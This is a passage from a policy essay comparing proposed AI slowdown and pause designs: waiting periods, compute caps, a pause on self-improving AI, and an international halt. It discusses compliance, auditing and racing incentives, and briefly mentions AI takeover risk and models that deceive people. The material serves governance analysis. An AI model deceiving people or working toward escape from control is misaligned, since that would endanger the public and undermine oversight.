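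A slowdown could also make existing AI cheaper. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from capability research to other uses. In their example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, or about 2.7 times as much. This would help businesses that have cut back on AI because of its price, but it would do much less for a hospital whose managers can't agree on who should check the AI's work.

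## What should advocates of a pause or slowdown conclude?

Advocates of a slowdown can fairly argue that we lose less by waiting while so much of present AI goes unused, but they shouldn't count on those unused gains to make companies cooperate. The proposals with the best chance of working limit AI research directly and let outsiders check compliance, so they would work about as well even if slow absorption had no effect on the race. No government has adopted such a proposal yet, and companies' voluntary delays have been short.

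### The debate in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes another year or two of this work would greatly reduce the risk.

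Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text calling for outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed, but told reporters it was only "a start". Within days Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the White House had also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

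In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large.

Other writers were meanwhile debating whether one company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign to make companies stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander, arguing that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and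 everyone would take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says the views are independent.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise between these positions, in which a company stops capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes that research if its rivals don't follow. Slow absorption could help, because a company whose customers have barely begun to use its models has plenty of product work for those staff. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

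A slowdown would also save the companies money, but *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) finds no public evidence that costs prompted the calls for one. Advocates might even welcome a commercial motive, since a company that profits from an agreement has some reason to keep it, though it may have a stronger reason to break it.

### Amodei's waiting period

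Amodei would let companies keep training more capable models. His main new limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to help improve later ones. This would slow AI-assisted research, but as he describes the rule, the company could still sell the new model immediately.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, though the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this gap as a sign of the pressure on the company from investors and the race. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals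 didn't could therefore lose most of its lead.

The delays would be modest even if everyone complied. Lifland published these forecasts from his group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay before AI matches top human AI researchers | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

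In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, because the company's research continued during it. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates more simply that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would delay that AI by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

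If slow absorption eased the pressure enough, a company could accept the longer wait without a law requiring it. Anthropic's choice suggests that it can't, at least while its sales are growing and its rivals are close behind. Companies might agree among themselves to wait longer, but Lawfare warns uncertainty about antitrust law discourages them from cooperating on safety. Amodei likewise says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

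### A cap on research computing

Larsen and Dean would first have each company log every job that runs on its AI chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Each company would then move computing out of capability research, which uses 64% of the total in their example. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the extremely rapid progress that might follow once AI automates AI research, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

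This design would put unused gains to use, since customers would get much of the computing and would probably buy it. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 2.7 times as much computing, so the company would take in about a third more than before if the unit price fell by half, and about a tenth less if it fell by two thirds.

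But a company that secretly kept 64% of its computing in research would have more than four times as much research computing as an equally large rival that obeyed the cap. If research speed rises with the square root of computing, as Parrack's estimates imply, the cheater would progress about twice as fast. A company that expects to automate AI research soon would value that speed more than the sales it gave up, so the plan depends on auditors catching violations. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other limit on AI research depends on the same disclosures, because a company could break the rules on computers that nobody monitors.

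A cap set as a share of computing also loosens as the company grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing, with 64 in capability research, and doubles its total every year. A 15% cap cuts research to 15 units at first. Two years later the company has 400 units, and the cap allows 60 for research, close to the original 64. OpenAI's computing roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate research would return to 64 units in about 16 months.

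In August the AI Futures Project listed stricter options. Companies might have to use all their computing power for customers during a temporary pause. Alternatively, they might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would publish the code and results from the safety research, with few exceptions, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its rivals.

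### A pause only for AI that improves AI

A narrower pause would forbid AI that speeds up AI research, chip design and closely related work, but allow nearly everything else. People could still use coding assistants to build apps, and developers could train specialist models for biology or mathematics. Other sciences might even advance faster for a while, because developers could redirect to biology the large sums they now spend on data and training exercises for automating AI research. In the long run, progress would probably be slower than self-improving AI could have made it.

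Companies would keep a large business under this design, which removes one strong reason to fight the pause or cheat. The design therefore relies more than the others on slow absorption easing the pressure to race. A developer that expects years of sales from existing uses might settle for them, but one racing toward automated research would regard those sales as a poor substitute.

Slow adoption could also make this ban harder to keep. The ban would restrict training in long-term planning and independent action, because those skills could help an AI take control. But a drop-in worker needs many of the same skills, and customers could use it with the least reorganizing. If slow sales make developers want to build one, the ban would hinder them.

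Inspectors would also have a difficult job. They would have to know what data and exercises went into each large training run, which is harder than counting chips. A model trained to write complex software might also turn out to be good at AI research, and its developer would have a strong incentive to claim this was an accident.

### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest of these designs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress toward such AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

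Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though a company like MedTech could keep an assistant built on it. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

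Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the halt with inspectors, intelligence agencies and sanctions, so it could work without companies' willing cooperation, even if slow absorption made them more eager to race. It does need willing governments, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

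Unused gains could make such a halt easier for the public to accept, but they would run out. In the earlier examples, slow users (k = 0.05) absorb half the gains from present AI in 14 years and three quarters in 28. After that, advocates would have to justify continuing the halt almost entirely by the danger of going further.

### Which designs need slow absorption to help?

The table gives the likely result for each design under each of the three possible effects of slow absorption on racing pressure. Nobody has tried these designs, so the results are inferences from how they work.

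| Design | Slow absorption eases pressure | Slow absorption raises pressure | Slow absorption makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | companies may accept longer waits | companies want short waits but can still sell new models at once | a law and inspectors are necessary |
| Cap on research computing | sales may make up for much of the lost research | sales help a little, and audits matter more | audits and penalties have to do the work |
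| Pause on AI that improves AI | the permitted business may satisfy companies | companies want to build agents close to the forbidden kind | the permitted business is a weak reason to comply |
| International halt | governments may find it easier to agree | companies lobby harder and may try to evade it | inspection and sanctions still apply |

The pause on self-improving AI could also work if slow absorption doesn't ease the pressure to race, but only with much closer inspection, which would remove much of its appeal. The waiting period and the cap can start as voluntary steps and become laws later. Advocates can support audited disclosures without first knowing how strong the pressure will be, because companies will find them easy to live with if it is low and governments will need them if it is high.

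### Is it easier to stop now or later?

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that every year of waiting makes a pause harder. AI that could do most jobs would be so valuable that companies would fight hard to keep developing it. It could also help small groups do AI research in secret, and inspectors might never find them.

Scher and colleagues give further reasons. The number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as many after three years, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of computers. And once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

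Some people instead want careful companies to race ahead and use their lead for safety work at the last moment, when better AI could help with it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as any other plan to get there before the bad guys. These companies may also have no lead to use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month.

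Society has yet to absorb much of what today's AI offers, but this supports an early pause less than it might seem to. Even more would be left to absorb if the pause came just after somebody built AI that could do most office work, so people could use the same argument every year to put off the pause until the next model. The better reason to pause early is that the temptation to keep going is smaller. Businesses have to reorganize before present models pay off, while AI that could replace office workers without such changes might earn its developer enormous sums almost immediately.

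Dickens thinks a later pause might be easier in one respect, because people who lose their jobs to AI may demand it. Slow absorption weakens this argument. If employers take years to adopt each new model, most job losses will come well after the capability that causes them, and voters may react too late. Meanwhile, AI may already be speeding up AI research. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

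### When a pause ends

Progress can build up during a pause and take effect when it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but allow everything else. If a company doubles its stock of chips each year, it can run a training job four times as large when the ban ends. If its researchers also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, that multiplies the gain by nine. The first model after the pause could be trained with 36 times as much effective computing as the last one before it.

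Without a pause, the company would have made the same gains in smaller steps, which would have given people time to notice problems. So a ban that covers only training may delay dangerous AI only briefly and then bring a large jump. Lifland's forecast for Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of the first effect. If the ban also stopped research into better methods, the company's jump would be fourfold. If the company had also bought no more chips, there would be no stored-up gain.

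Larsen and Dean's cap would allow some progress while it was in force, but lifting it could still cause an abrupt change. The company that grew from 100 to 400 units under a 15% cap has 60 in capability research. Returning immediately to 64% would raise that to 256. Raising the cap by five percentage points every quarter would spread the increase over about two and a half years. Customers might also slow the change, because they would by then be paying for most of those chips and the company would lose revenue by moving them to research.

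However, more absorption during the pause could intensify the race afterward. Customers who had learned to work with AI would absorb the next model sooner, so whoever launched it first would earn more.

Scher and colleagues face a different version of this problem, since their agreement leaves existing chips in place. A country that abandoned the halt could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that run by a decade or more, but people would lose the use of present AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under inspection and lift the halt only once certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems.

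The opposite fear is that AI development would never restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. Unused gains support this view a little, because a society that keeps getting more out of old models during a pause will regularly be reminded of what better ones might do.

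### Would helping customers make restraint easier?

Governments and companies could train workers, redesign jobs and share what works. Advocates could treat this as a safety measure because it gives developers a way to grow without a new model. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect something similar to happen without any agreement. They cite an estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They argue that building data centers more slowly would let developers concentrate on useful applications.

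Profits can also pay for caution. Decker argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford monitoring and delays. CA23 lists influence over policy as one benefit of Anthropic's commercial success.

The case against is that customers' money pays for research, as it does at Anthropic. Better customers may also make the next model more valuable. The earlier example of two developers sharing a market can show how much this matters. Either could break an agreement by building the next system alone at a cost of 30 and taking the whole market.

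| How customers absorb the present system | How they would absorb the next one | Gain from breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| slowly (0.05) | slowly (0.05) | 20 |
| quickly (0.20), after help that works only with this system | slowly (0.05) | 3 |
| quickly (0.20), after help that carries over | quickly (0.20) | 70 |
| slowly (0.05) | almost without a lag (1) | 135 |
| quickly (0.20), after help | almost without a lag (1) | 118 |

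Helping customers nearly removes the temptation if what they learn is useful only with the present system, but more than triples it if what they learn carries over to the next one. Training in how to check AI's work or redesign a job probably would carry over, so an advocate who believes that slow customers ease the race should worry about such training. If developers expect the next system to avoid the lag anyway, helping customers reduces the temptation slightly but leaves it very large.

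Advocates of a pause or slowdown have reason to seek limits on research before they promote wider use, or at least to pursue both together. A fixed limit on research computing would be safer than a percentage cap, because under a 15% cap, every 85 units of computing that customers pay for let the developer use another 15 for research. Governments could also teach hospitals and schools to use older or open-weight models, which would send less money to frontier companies.
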